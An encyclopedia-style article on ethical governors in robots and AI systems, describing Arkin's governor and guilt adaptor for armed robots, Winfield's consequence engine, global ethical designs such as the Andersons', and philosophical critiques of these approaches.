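# Ethical governors in AI systems: from vetoing actions to weighing values and directing deliberation

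## What an ethical governor is

An ethical governor is a part of a robot or other AI system that regulates, on ethical grounds, what the rest of the system does. It checks or steers the output of the governed system, the program that does the main task, such as driving a car or planning a delivery round. The governed system may be a planner, a robot's controller or a software agent. Research on governors belongs to machine ethics, the branch of computer science that studies how to build moral reasoning into machines.

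Definitions of an ethical governor vary in breadth. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a narrow kind, in which the governed system submits each plan before acting on it and the governor allows or disallows the plan according to existing rules. Blocking an action without supplying another is a veto. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021) uses "governor module" more broadly, for a component that regulates a system's actions, helps it make ethical decisions, or both.

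The name comes from the governor on a steam engine. In 1788 James Watt adapted a device with spinning balls to control the flow of steam to his engine's cylinders. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and closed the valve a little; when it slowed, they sank and the valve opened again. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation traces the word "governor" through Latin to the Greek *kybernetes*, a steersman. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues designed a governor to keep armed robots within ethical bounds, which Arkin compared to the way Watt's device kept an engine within set bounds of performance.

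The comparison is loose, because Watt's governor corrects a speed that the engine has already reached, whereas Arkin's module checks a response before the robot carries it out. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, called the metaphor "dangerously misleading". He argued that the robot's designer or operator has a conflict of interest that the steam engine never involved. An engine's owner wants a steady speed, but whoever sends out an armed robot may want to take a shot that the governor blocks. Matthias also denied that morality consists in correcting deviations from some reference action, because this view leaves out conscience and dissent. His point about interests matters more in practice, since an operator who dislikes a governor's vetoes has a reason to weaken it.

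### Why designers keep the module separate

Designers could instead spread ethical considerations through all of a robot's code. The main argument against this, according to Slocombe and Dennis, is that a separate governor can stay simple and predictable while the rest of the system grows complicated. For example, a short set of readable rules can check the action a deep neural network selects, even if nobody can follow in detail how the network selected it.

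*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) extends this division into the governor itself. Several evidential reasoners work out the ethically relevant facts or outcomes of a proposed action, and an arbiter uses them to reach a verdict. An engineer can then verify the arbiter's reasoning without also verifying that a camera recognises people correctly. The two parts also have different speed requirements, since the evidential reasoners must assess a changing scene in time, while the arbiter only has to reason quickly over facts already in logical form.

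Separation also makes a governor easier to reuse. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the whole point of his architecture was to make it general, and that his group had already developed a version for health care.

The simplicity has a drawback, though. A governor that forbids killing under all circumstances needs information only about whether an action would kill someone, and it relies on other components to report that accurately. One that may permit a single death to prevent fifty needs information about the whole situation. Slocombe and Dennis point out that the rules of such a module are easier to verify than the many contexts in which it would have to apply them. They also suspect that more complex systems will need more complex governors. If so, the best reason for a separate module, its simplicity, weakens in the complex systems where people would most want one. A separate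 module is also a single point of failure.

### Where the module sits and when it acts

Slocombe and Dennis describe two ways to add an ethical module to a system, and the drawbacks of each. A module placed before decision-making screens all potential actions and passes on only the permissible ones for comparison. This takes a great deal of processing before the system considers anything else. A module placed beside decision-making works more like a conscience, approving or rejecting the options the system draws up. It needs less processing, but an attacker could find and remove it, because the rest of the system can run without it. If all the system's reasoning passed through the ethical part, removing that part would stop the reasoning too.

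On their account, most existing ideas about governors place the module beside decision-making, where it inhibits some options without interfering with the governed system's ability to generate them.

Slocombe and Dennis also ask at what point the module intervenes in deliberation, the process by which the governed system generates, compares and chooses among possible actions. They say, without implying that the AI has feelings, that it *conceives of* an action when the action is a possible solution to a problem, *desires* it when it is the preferred solution, and *performs* it when carrying it out.

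A care robot delivering a tray might find a frail patient standing in the corridor, where the quickest solution is to push past. A governor that works at the conceiving stage excludes pushing from the list of options. At the desiring stage, pushing stays on the list, but the governor either bars the robot from preferring it or ranks it so low that only an emergency could bring it to the top. At the performing stage, the planner has already picked pushing as the best option, and the governor stops the command before it reaches the wheels. The robot then stands still or continues its previous task until the planner finds something else to do.

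Slocombe and Dennis took the term "governor module" from Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, science-fiction stories about a part-organic security robot that has hacked its own module. In one story, a robot with a working module wants its owner dead but cannot kill her, so the module seems to act only at the stage of performing an action.

A module's rules can also list either permitted actions or, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, prohibited ones. The first kind of list blocks any action the designer didn't foresee, while the second allows it. This choice could determine whether the robot in the corridor may take an unusual detour, harmless or harmful.

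### From the veto to wider powers

Slocombe and Dennis wrote in 2021 that ethical governors began as modules that compared a proposed action with ethical rules and then allowed or vetoed it. The idea had since "evolved", they wrote, to include modules that weigh competing values, suggest actions of their own, or otherwise direct the behaviour or deliberation of the system they govern.

Four powers follow from that claim: to block, to weigh, to propose and to direct.

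- **Block:** the governor stops a proposed action.
- **Weigh:** it compares what several values, such as safety and privacy, imply for the options, and reaches one verdict.
- **Propose:** it puts forward an action that the governed system never suggested.
- **Direct:** it sets the terms on which the governed system deliberates, for instance by demanding a wider search when every option on offer would leave a person in danger.

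Dennis and Fisher call a system reactive if it only vetoes or ranks the options that the underlying system suggests, and proactive if it can suggest a separate course of action. A proactive governor therefore needs some knowledge of what the robot could do, as well as what it should not do.

"Evolved" may not be the right word. Slocombe and Dennis themselves report that Arkin's governor, one of the earliest, could veto actions but also, after accepting a target, chose the weapon settings and release position that would limit collateral damage. If the first governors already selected among options, governors did not simply gain their powers one after another.

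### Explicit ethical agents and BDI agents

Part of the literature sorts machines by how ethics enters their behaviour, and governors have a disputed place in that scheme. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor (2009) described an *ethical impact agent* as one that merely has ethical effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has safeguards built into its design, such as a cash machine's check for available funds before it pays out. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can do this too, but also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, which he described as acting *from* ethics and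 not merely according to it.

Dennis and Fisher count governors as explicit agents because these modules reason about ethical concepts. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) instead classify an unmanned vehicle with Arkin's governor as an implicit agent. Under their definition, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation, and a governor that removes every unethical option makes violation impossible. An agent is explicit, in their view, only if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. They conclude that harm done by an implicit agent is evidence of a defect, and ordinary product liability can apply, whereas the law would need something closer to a standard of due care for an explicit agent.

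The two groups agree about how the machine works, but Dennis and Fisher look at the reasoning inside it, while Dyrkolbotn and colleagues look at what an outside observer can guarantee about the whole vehicle. Moor allowed that one machine can belong to more than one kind. The dispute still bears on the wider powers. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that a car needs some explicit ethical agency if it breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. A governor that only enforces the traffic rule would prevent this.

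Several governors are BDI agents, programs that choose plans based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's current information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives the example rule "if you believe there is an obstacle then stop". Because each belief and rule is a separate, readable item in the program, an engineer can trace a decision back to the belief that triggered it. Dennis and Fisher value this style of programming for the same reason. Their example is Ethan, a system in which a BDI agent compared emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft by the ethical principles each would violate.

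### Designs without a governor

Some researchers reject a separate ethical module and instead design systems that treat every decision as an ethical one. Dennis calls these global ethical systems. Using a governor, by contrast, assumes that some of a machine's reasoning does not directly involve ethics.

Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, built the best-developed example, called case-supported principle-based behaviour. Ethicists first judge particular cases, and a learning program called GenEth extracts a general principle from their judgements. Each possible action gets a score for each of several duties, such as minimising harm, honouring commitments and respecting autonomy. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. The principle consists of several clauses, each setting a minimum difference for every duty. The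 first action is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

Suppose a clause requires a gain of at least 1 on safety and tolerates a loss of up to 2 on privacy. An action that scores 2 points better than its rival on safety and 1 point worse on privacy meets both bounds, so it is preferred. If it were 3 points worse on privacy, it would fail that clause however much safer it was. The principle therefore differs from a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain on one duty can always outweigh a loss on another. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that a robot can use the principle to sort its whole list of actions, because the principle can decide between any two.

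Dennis and Fisher describe an eldercare application in which a simulated robot had six possible actions, including reminding a patient to take medication, notifying a human overseer and charging its own battery. Charging counts as an ethical choice here because "maintain readiness" is one of the robot's duties, and a robot with a flat battery cannot help anyone. Most designers would leave charging to the robot's ordinary controller.

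*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) relies on formal logic instead of learning from cases. Slocombe and Dennis interpret the paper as having the robot decide all its actions with a deontic logic, a logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Nallur credits the paper with the first rule-based governor, while the survey *Machine Ethics* credits Arkin with the earliest practical proposal. If Slocombe and Dennis are right, the robot has no separate decision-maker for the logic to govern, so Arkin's proposal can still be considered the first.

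The argument for a global system starts from the fact that it is hard to say in advance which decisions will raise ethical questions. A robot can charge at noon on most days without harm, but doing so is wrong when a patient needs a reminder at that time. A governor with no rule about charging would miss this. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) adds that the principle guiding the robot can also be used to justify its actions, and in that design the principle covers everything the robot does. A global system also has some protection from tampering, because its ethics is not in a separate part that an attacker could remove while leaving the machine working.

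Dennis and Fisher, however, expect most everyday situations to raise at most one ethical consideration, and often none, as when a robot answers the front door. Running a full ethical comparison each time would waste effort. The comparison is also hard to get right, because even the small eldercare case divided the space of options into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features. Nallur reports that Bringsjord's group, which used logic, found it hard to maintain guarantees about behaviour once rules and situations contradicted each other even slightly. A global system also requires its builders to write the whole decision-maker in ethical terms, so it cannot be added to an existing planner or neural network, as a governor can.

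The two designs differ in how the machine chooses among actions that are all acceptable. A governor that only blocks actions leaves this choice to the governed system's ordinary goals, whereas the Andersons' machine uses its ethical principle to choose. The coverage of ethical checks does not by itself separate the designs, because a governor could in principle inspect every action, including battery charging. A governor that ranks all the options and imposes its first choice is already close to the Andersons' design, even if its code is in a separate module.

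## Blocking actions that break rules

Arkin designed his governor for armed robots that would select and attack targets on their own. He built it at Georgia Tech with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, and the US Army Research Office paid for the work. In his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the goal as an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The laws of war are international law, such as the Geneva Conventions. Rules of engagement are a military's own instructions about when its forces may or must use force in a particular operation.

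Arkin hypothesized that autonomous robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) lists Arkin's reasons, including that a robot does not need to protect itself, has no emotions that could affect its judgement, and can combine information from several sources faster than a person can. The work remained a research project, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear whether the US Defense Department would ever use the system.

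### The formal rule

The governed system is the robot's behavioural controller, which proposes responses to sensor data. The governor sits between this controller and the hardware that fires the weapons, so every lethal response has to pass through it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner restated the design formally in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012).

Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let ρ be the response that the controller proposes in the current situation. Some of the lethal responses in P are ethical, and others are unethical. If we call these two groups E and U, the governor treats a proposed lethal response as follows:

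- If ρ is in E, the governor passes it on to the weapons.
- If ρ is in U, the governor replaces it with ø, the null response, and the robot does not fire.

The 2009 version had only these two results. The 2012 statement also lets the governor replace an unethical response with an ethically acceptable alternative.

This rule covers only lethal responses, so it would not apply to a robot that injured a bystander by driving into a fence, unless someone had classed driving as a lethal response. The governor also has no direct access to E and U. It uses a finite set of human-written constraints, C, and treats a response as unethical if they rule it out on the available evidence. The guarantee that the robot will never carry out a response in U therefore depends on the quality of the constraints and the evidence.

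### Constraints and evidence

Each constraint in C has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a marker showing whether it is active, a plain-language description and a logical formula. The governor reasons only with the formula, but the description lets an operator read why the governor blocked an attack.

One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Under its formula, the prohibition applies if the robot has identified the target as an enemy and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

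The design keeps constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory because these laws rarely change, and it requires two people to approve any change to these constraints. Constraints from the rules of engagement go into short-term memory, which the military fills for each mission. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement.

The evidential reasoner turns sensor data, mission information and the proposed response into logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks). The governor recomputes these statements each time the controller proposes a response, so an earlier approval does not carry over when the scene changes. The design also assumes that the robot's perception attaches a degree of certainty to each identification. A threshold set before the mission determines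 how much certainty an attack requires.

A constraint reasoner then acts as the arbiter. It works through these steps:

1. Confirm that the robot has authority to use lethal force, that there is a military need and that a person has accepted responsibility.
2. Check that the identification of the target is certain enough.
3. Test every active prohibition. If even one applies, block the attack.
4. Test the obligations. If none applies, block the attack.
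5. Look for a way of attacking that keeps civilian harm proportionate. If there is none, block the attack.

The reasoner reaches the obligations in step 4 only if no prohibition in step 3 applies, so an obligation to attack enemy convoys can never outweigh a prohibition on hitting a hospital. Step 4 also makes the governor stricter than a plain list of prohibited actions, because the robot can fire only if a rule of engagement requires the attack.

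When the algorithm blocks an attack on an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded, the robot also reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

### Choosing a weapon and where to release it

Step 5 applies the principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks that cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military purpose. Arkin's group used a demanding version, the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older principle of double effect can excuse civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. Walzer's version also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths as far as possible.

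The collateral damage estimator carries out this step. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers each position from which the robot could destroy the target with that weapon. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, estimates casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total.

The estimator then compares this harm with the target's military necessity, a score from 1 to 5 for how much the target matters to the mission. A score of 1 permits an attack only if there is no collateral damage. A score of 2 permits low damage, 3 and 4 permit medium damage, and 5 permits high damage, although the prohibitions still apply. If the harm is too great, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If there are no weapons left to try, the governor blocks the attack.

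The designers made up the figures for the prototype. They assumed that a 500-pound guided bomb would be 90% effective against a small convoy and would harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. For a Hellfire missile, the figures were 20% and 20 feet.

The estimator does not always find the least harmful attack, because its search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result. If the bomb would kill one civilian, which the target's score allows, and the missile would kill none, the estimator would choose the bomb without evaluating the missile. It minimises harm when choosing a release position for a given weapon, but it puts effectiveness first when choosing the weapon. This falls short of Walzer's requirement, unless the difference in effectiveness justifies the extra death.

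### The demonstrations

The designers tested the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. In the two scenarios they described in detail, a simulated unmanned aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two bombs. They set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. The targets had a military necessity of 2, which allowed only low collateral damage.

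In the first scenario, loosely based on a real event, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the controller ordered an attack. The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the evidential reasoner reported that the soldiers were near one. The governor blocked the attack because attacks near such landmarks were prohibited.

In the second, the aircraft found an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and a rule of engagement required the aircraft to attack it. The estimator rejected release positions from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital, because a prohibition protected it. It also rejected those from which the bomb would have damaged the apartment building, because the civilian harm would have been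 too great for a target of this importance. It found a position that spared both buildings, and the governor approved the attack, even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

These demonstrations show that the algorithm can stop or redirect a controller that would otherwise always fire, but not how often it would make mistakes in battle, since the designers gave no error rates or comparison with human soldiers. The simulator also supplied the facts that would be hardest to establish in a real war, such as who was a combatant and which building was a hospital. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that identifying targets accurately was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed machines could eventually do it better than people.

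### What the governor did besides blocking

Even in 2009, the governor did more than veto actions. It chose the weapon and the release position, which changed the attack that the controller had proposed. It also weighed civilian harm against military importance, mostly by using a fixed table.

When the governor blocked an attack, it reported the violated constraint to the robot's deliberative system, which plans missions. That system or a human commander could then look for another course of action. The governor was also designed to warn the operator of a possible violation. If the robot was too uncertain about a target to attack it, the design allowed the robot to manoeuvre to identify the target better.

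These extra powers were narrow. The estimator could change how the aircraft attacked, but it could not suggest watching the convoy instead. After a block, the simulated aircraft resumed its mission. The notice to the planner could start a new search, but the governor did not set its terms. Shim and Arkin's later healthcare governor went further by proposing its own actions.

### Restricting the robot after a mistake

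The governor uses an estimate of the harm to check an attack before it happens. Arkin's group added a second module, the ethical adaptor, for cases where the estimate is wrong. The adaptor keeps a running number that the designers call guilt. They stress that this is only a variable that changes the robot's behaviour, and that the robot does not feel anything.

After each attack, the robot uses its sensors and reports from people on the ground to estimate the actual harm. The adaptor compares this figure with the governor's earlier estimate. If the actual harm exceeds the governor's estimate by more than a set threshold, the guilt value rises. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise it.

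The size of the increase comes from a formula adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is the seriousness of the event, and θ is a guilt threshold that the operators set for each robot before the mission. The factor a lowers the result as military necessity rises. It is 1 when necessity is low, 0.75 when medium and 0.5 when high. The adaptor calculates β as the weighted sum of four kinds of harm, plus an adjustment from the operator.

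In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter bombed an enemy unit after the governor had predicted no civilian harm. The bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculated β as follows, with no adjustment from the operator:

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
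| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Civilian building damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows measure how far the harm exceeded the allowed level, so the 1 in the third row does not mean one death. The points add up to 77. The mission had medium importance and the example left out θ, so the increase was 0.75 × 77 = 57.75.

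Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. The guilt value of 57.75 was above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them for the rest of the mission. The helicopter attacked its next target with a missile and again killed more noncombatants than the governor had predicted. This raised the guilt value to its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The helicopter could still do reconnaissance, but it could not attack again until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrode the adaptor and accepted responsibility.

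The adaptor resembles Watt's steam governor more than the ethical governor does, because the adaptor responds to deviations after they happen. However, Watt's valve reopens when the engine slows, while the guilt value can only rise during a mission. The robot therefore becomes progressively less destructive when its predictions fail, which is sensible if nobody yet knows why they failed.

The two deaths themselves contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest came from harm beyond the permitted level. If the governor had correctly predicted two deaths that the target's importance allowed, the comparison would not have raised the guilt value at all. The designers intended guilt to follow only from unintended effects, and they chose the weights arbitrarily to demonstrate the mechanism. Even so, "guilt" here mostly measures prediction errors, whereas a person might feel guilty about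 deaths they had expected.

### Whether obeying the laws of war is ethical

Matthias argued that Arkin's design confuses laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. A soldier can obey the law and still act immorally, so a robot that follows the law perfectly might do the same. The objection is strongest against the rules of engagement, because one side in the conflict writes them.

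Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, interviewed Matthias about this. He said that closed groups of military officials draw up the rules of engagement without democratic control. He argued that morality is supposed to be impartial, so a moral robot would sometimes have to favour the enemy, and that a military has no interest in building such a robot. He wanted independent outsiders to design any such module, and the public to be able to inspect its code.

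According to Sharkey, Matthias's other main point was that Arkin's governor lacks the autonomy needed for moral agency because it cannot question the commands it receives. Soldiers have sometimes refused immoral orders, and Matthias mentioned Germans who saved lives by doing so under the Nazis. He also thought "ethical advisor" would be a more accurate name, since the military can adjust or override the governor when it considers a target important enough.

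Arkin's group replied that they had claimed only that a robot could behave more ethically than human soldiers, not that it would be perfectly ethical. They also argued that the laws of war already contain much of what people mean by compassion, since they protect civilians, the wounded and civilian property. They concluded that a robot that follows these laws strictly would show compassion in its conduct, even without a separate model of the emotion. As for overrides, the design requires two people to approve changes to the constraints drawn from the laws of war, and an operator who overrides the adaptor must submit to an external review.

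The governor can also refuse an order in a limited sense, since it blocks an attack that violates a constraint even if someone has authorised the mission. In a survey that Arkin reported, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. But the governor can refuse only on grounds already in C. It cannot object to the constraints themselves, which is the kind of dissent Matthias had in mind.

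The two-person rule for overrides protects the laws of war in long-term memory, but whoever sets a target's military necessity score can loosen the governor without an override. Raising the score from 2 to 5 makes the governor permit high collateral damage where it previously allowed only low damage. Matthias's concern about the operator's interests therefore applies to this ordinary setting as well as to the emergency override.

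How much the objection matters depends on what the governor would replace. If a military is going to deploy an armed robot anyway, adding a module that blocks attacks on hospitals is an improvement, whether or not its verdicts count as moral judgements. If the robot would replace soldiers who might refuse an immoral order, the chance of that refusal is lost, and the governor does not restore it. Matthias himself accepted that someone might be able to build a machine that acted better than a human in war if enough conditions were met, but he denied that those conditions hold in the real world.

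### Situations that the rules leave out

A list of rules covers only the situations its writers thought of. Matthias similarly said in the interview about self-driving cars that even a car a programmer has tested extensively may meet a traffic situation nobody foresaw. A battlefield is at least as varied, and opponents have a reason to create situations the rules do not cover.

In the funeral scenario, for example, the prohibition protected the mourners only because they were near a landmark. If they had held the funeral in an open field in the same kill zone, none of the prohibitions the designers listed for the scenario would have applied. Someone also had to decide beforehand that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, since the constraint's description of cultural property does not mention cemeteries.

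Arkin had two answers to the general worry. The first was to limit the domain, where he told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". He and his colleagues thought that simple logic was enough for the laws of war, but that healthcare or close relationships between people and robots would need a richer logic of obligation. The second was to have the algorithm block an attack unless some rule requires it, so the robot does not fire in a situation that no rule covers.

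A broad obligation can undo the protection this default gives. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies to every enemy convoy, even in circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. The robot will then hold fire only if a prohibition covers those circumstances. Holding fire can also be the wrong choice, for example if the robot could have protected civilians from an attack, and a governor that only restrains lethal force cannot detect this failure.

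The rules of engagement are also less explicit than Arkin suggested. Sharkey repeats Matthias's example of a rule from the conflict in Kosovo, which allowed soldiers to use minimum force against someone about to endanger life if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply this rule, a robot would have to judge the person's intentions, the alternatives and the minimum force needed. A programmer cannot reduce these to simple conditions like "the target is near a landmark" without making most of the difficult judgements in advance. *Robots and respect*, a paper on autonomous weapons, treats this as a separate problem from machine perception, because a robot could recognise every object in a scene and still misunderstand the context.

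Matthias also claimed that the rules contradict each other. In the interview he cited one Kosovo rule that protected civilians and another that made any enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target. He read the second as covering civilian airliners. Arkin's algorithm could handle this conflict because it tests prohibitions first, so the robot would not fire if it recognised the aircraft as civilian. But the algorithm cannot resolve a conflict between two obligations, or handle a case where the right course is to break a prohibition. Governors that let values override rules have to deal with such cases.

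Arkin and colleagues also proposed that a review after each mission could turn the causes of the system's accumulated guilt into new prohibitions, although they had not yet built this part. The review would add prohibitions only after someone had been harmed, and only for the kinds of harm that the adaptor measures.

The estimator handled unforeseen situations better than the list of prohibitions did. None of the prohibitions in the second scenario mentioned taxis, but the estimator still counted the people in the taxi as possible casualties because it calculated where the bomb would do harm.

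## Predicting what each action would lead to

Arkin's governor could not detect when doing nothing would let someone come to harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a governor for such cases at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and described it in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Their governor, which they called a consequence engine, simulates each action the robot could take next, including standing still, and compares the predicted outcomes.

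### How the consequence engine works

The robot has an internal model, which is a simulation of itself, its controller and its surroundings, including any people moving nearby. Twice a second, the engine goes through these steps:

1. Get the current positions and headings of the robot and the people from a tracking system.
2. Take one action from a list of possible next actions, and simulate the next ten seconds as if the robot had chosen it.
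3. Score how dangerous the predicted outcome is for the robot and for each person. In the designers' example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other action on the list.
5. Compare the scores using a "safety/ethical logic", and pass the result to the controller, which selects an action.

The simulator and the scoring together act as the evidential reasoner, and the safety/ethical logic is the arbiter. The engine runs in parallel with the controller, and the robot can work normally without it, so the engine is a module beside decision-making in Slocombe and Dennis's sense.

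Designers can also change the rule for judging outcomes without changing the simulator. In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield explained that a "bad" outcome could be one that is unsafe, breaks something like Asimov's laws, or violates an industry standard.

### Comparing actions instead of testing each one

Winfield's earlier outline, in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), started with a veto based on predictions. The engine would inhibit unsafe actions, and the controller would choose among the rest as usual. He then extended this to finding the action that would minimise harm to a human. The 2014 rule combines the two ideas:

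- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on all the actions that are safe for the robot and leaves the choice to the controller.
- Otherwise, the engine passes on only the action or actions that are least unsafe for the human, even if they put the robot at risk.

For example, suppose a person is walking towards a hole without looking, and a robot nearby has three possible moves. The simulator predicts how close the person and the robot will each come to the hole in the next ten seconds. Reaching the hole scores 10, coming within a metre of it scores 4, and staying further away scores 0.

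| Robot's move | Person's closest distance to the hole | Person's score | Robot's closest distance to the hole | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to its goal | 0 m | 10 | 1.5 m | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 m | 10 | 2 m | 0 |
| Cross the person's path | 0.6 m | 4 | 0.4 m | 4 |

The person's scores differ, so the second branch applies. The engine sends only the third move to the controller, although it is the worst one for the robot. If the person were walking away from the hole, their score would be 0 in every row, so the first branch would apply and the controller could choose between continuing and standing still.

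A veto that blocked every move with a score above 0 for the person would reject all three moves. The robot would then stand still, and the person would fall. A looser veto that blocked only scores above 4 would give the right answer here, but its designer would have had to guess that limit in advance. The comparison doesn't need a limit, because it looks for the lowest score on the list. But the engine has to simulate the whole list before it can pass anything on, whereas a veto can be applied to a single action by itself.

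The scores also have to be coarse, because two simulations rarely give exactly the same distance. A rule that compared raw distances would almost never use the first branch, and the robot would abandon its task to keep someone a centimetre further from a hole.

The second branch, as written, ignores the robot's safety. If two moves protect the person equally well and one destroys the robot, the engine allows both. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, fixed this in a version they wrote to verify the engine formally. It keeps the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, then from these selects those with the least harm to the robot. The robot then picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

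Winfield wrote on Robohub that the engine "doesn't tell the robot what to do, it tells it what not to do", and Nallur describes it the same way. This is accurate for the first branch, which leaves the controller a choice. But in the second branch, the engine may exclude every action except one, which amounts to choosing it. The engine can still choose only from its list, whereas a later governor, from 2019, can request more options.

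### The experiments with one and two people in danger

The designers tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. One e-puck, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine and a goal on the far side of the hole. Other e-pucks stood in for humans. They could not sense the hole, but they used infrared sensors to turn away from anything close in front of them.

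The program on robot A used a slightly different method from the published rule. Dennis and colleagues explain that it scored each action by a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the proxy humans and closeness to them. Robot A then took the action with the highest score. A weighted sum gives the same results as the rule if danger to a human has a large enough weight, and the designers chose their weights for this purpose.

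In the first trial, robot A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, a proxy human headed straight for the hole. Robot A started towards its goal, left its path when the engine predicted that the proxy would fall, and drove close enough to make the proxy turn away. It succeeded in every run, although Winfield and colleagues did not state how many runs there were. The method depended on the proxy turning away automatically, whereas a person looking at a phone might not swerve.

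The third trial added a second proxy human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014) gave the results of the 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper:

| Proxy humans rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the runs where robot A rescued neither proxy, it had enough time to rescue one. The videos showed it starting towards one and then turning towards the other. The engine made a new decision every half second and kept no record of the previous one, so a small change in the robots' positions could reverse its choice. The successful runs depended on chance differences in where and when the robots started. Sometimes these differences meant that the engine detected danger to one proxy first, and robot A was already committed to that rescue by the time the engine detected danger to the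 other.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two proxies, but they decided that such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save. Deciding whether to stick with a choice is much easier, because rescuing either proxy is better than rescuing neither. If robot A had picked one at random and remembered its choice, it would probably have rescued at least one proxy in most of the 14 failed runs.

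The designers noted that the rule closely resembles Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. They cautioned that this does not make the robot ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield quoted advice he had received to claim only that, if consequences matter at all in ethics, the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, not that it can find the right action overall. For instance, the engine cannot represent a promise or a person's wish to be left alone.

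### Errors of prediction

A simulated rescue is useful only if the people and the robot then move roughly as predicted. Robot A's model assumed that a proxy human would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. The model's map of the arena was programmed in advance, so it could not adjust to changes in the surroundings. The robot also relied on an external motion-capture system for everyone's position, which gave it much better information than its own camera would.

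Frequent updates correct some of these errors. Every half second, the engine replaces its predictions with new ones based on the latest positions, so they improve as robot A approaches the person. This helps only if the robot still has time to act on the better predictions.

Blum measured the errors in a follow-up experiment, described in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018). Six e-pucks drove around an arena for about eight minutes while the simulator predicted their paths. The typical error, as a share of the distance travelled, grew steadily as the simulator predicted further ahead. Most of the error probably came from the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were misaligned with the arena by about three degrees.

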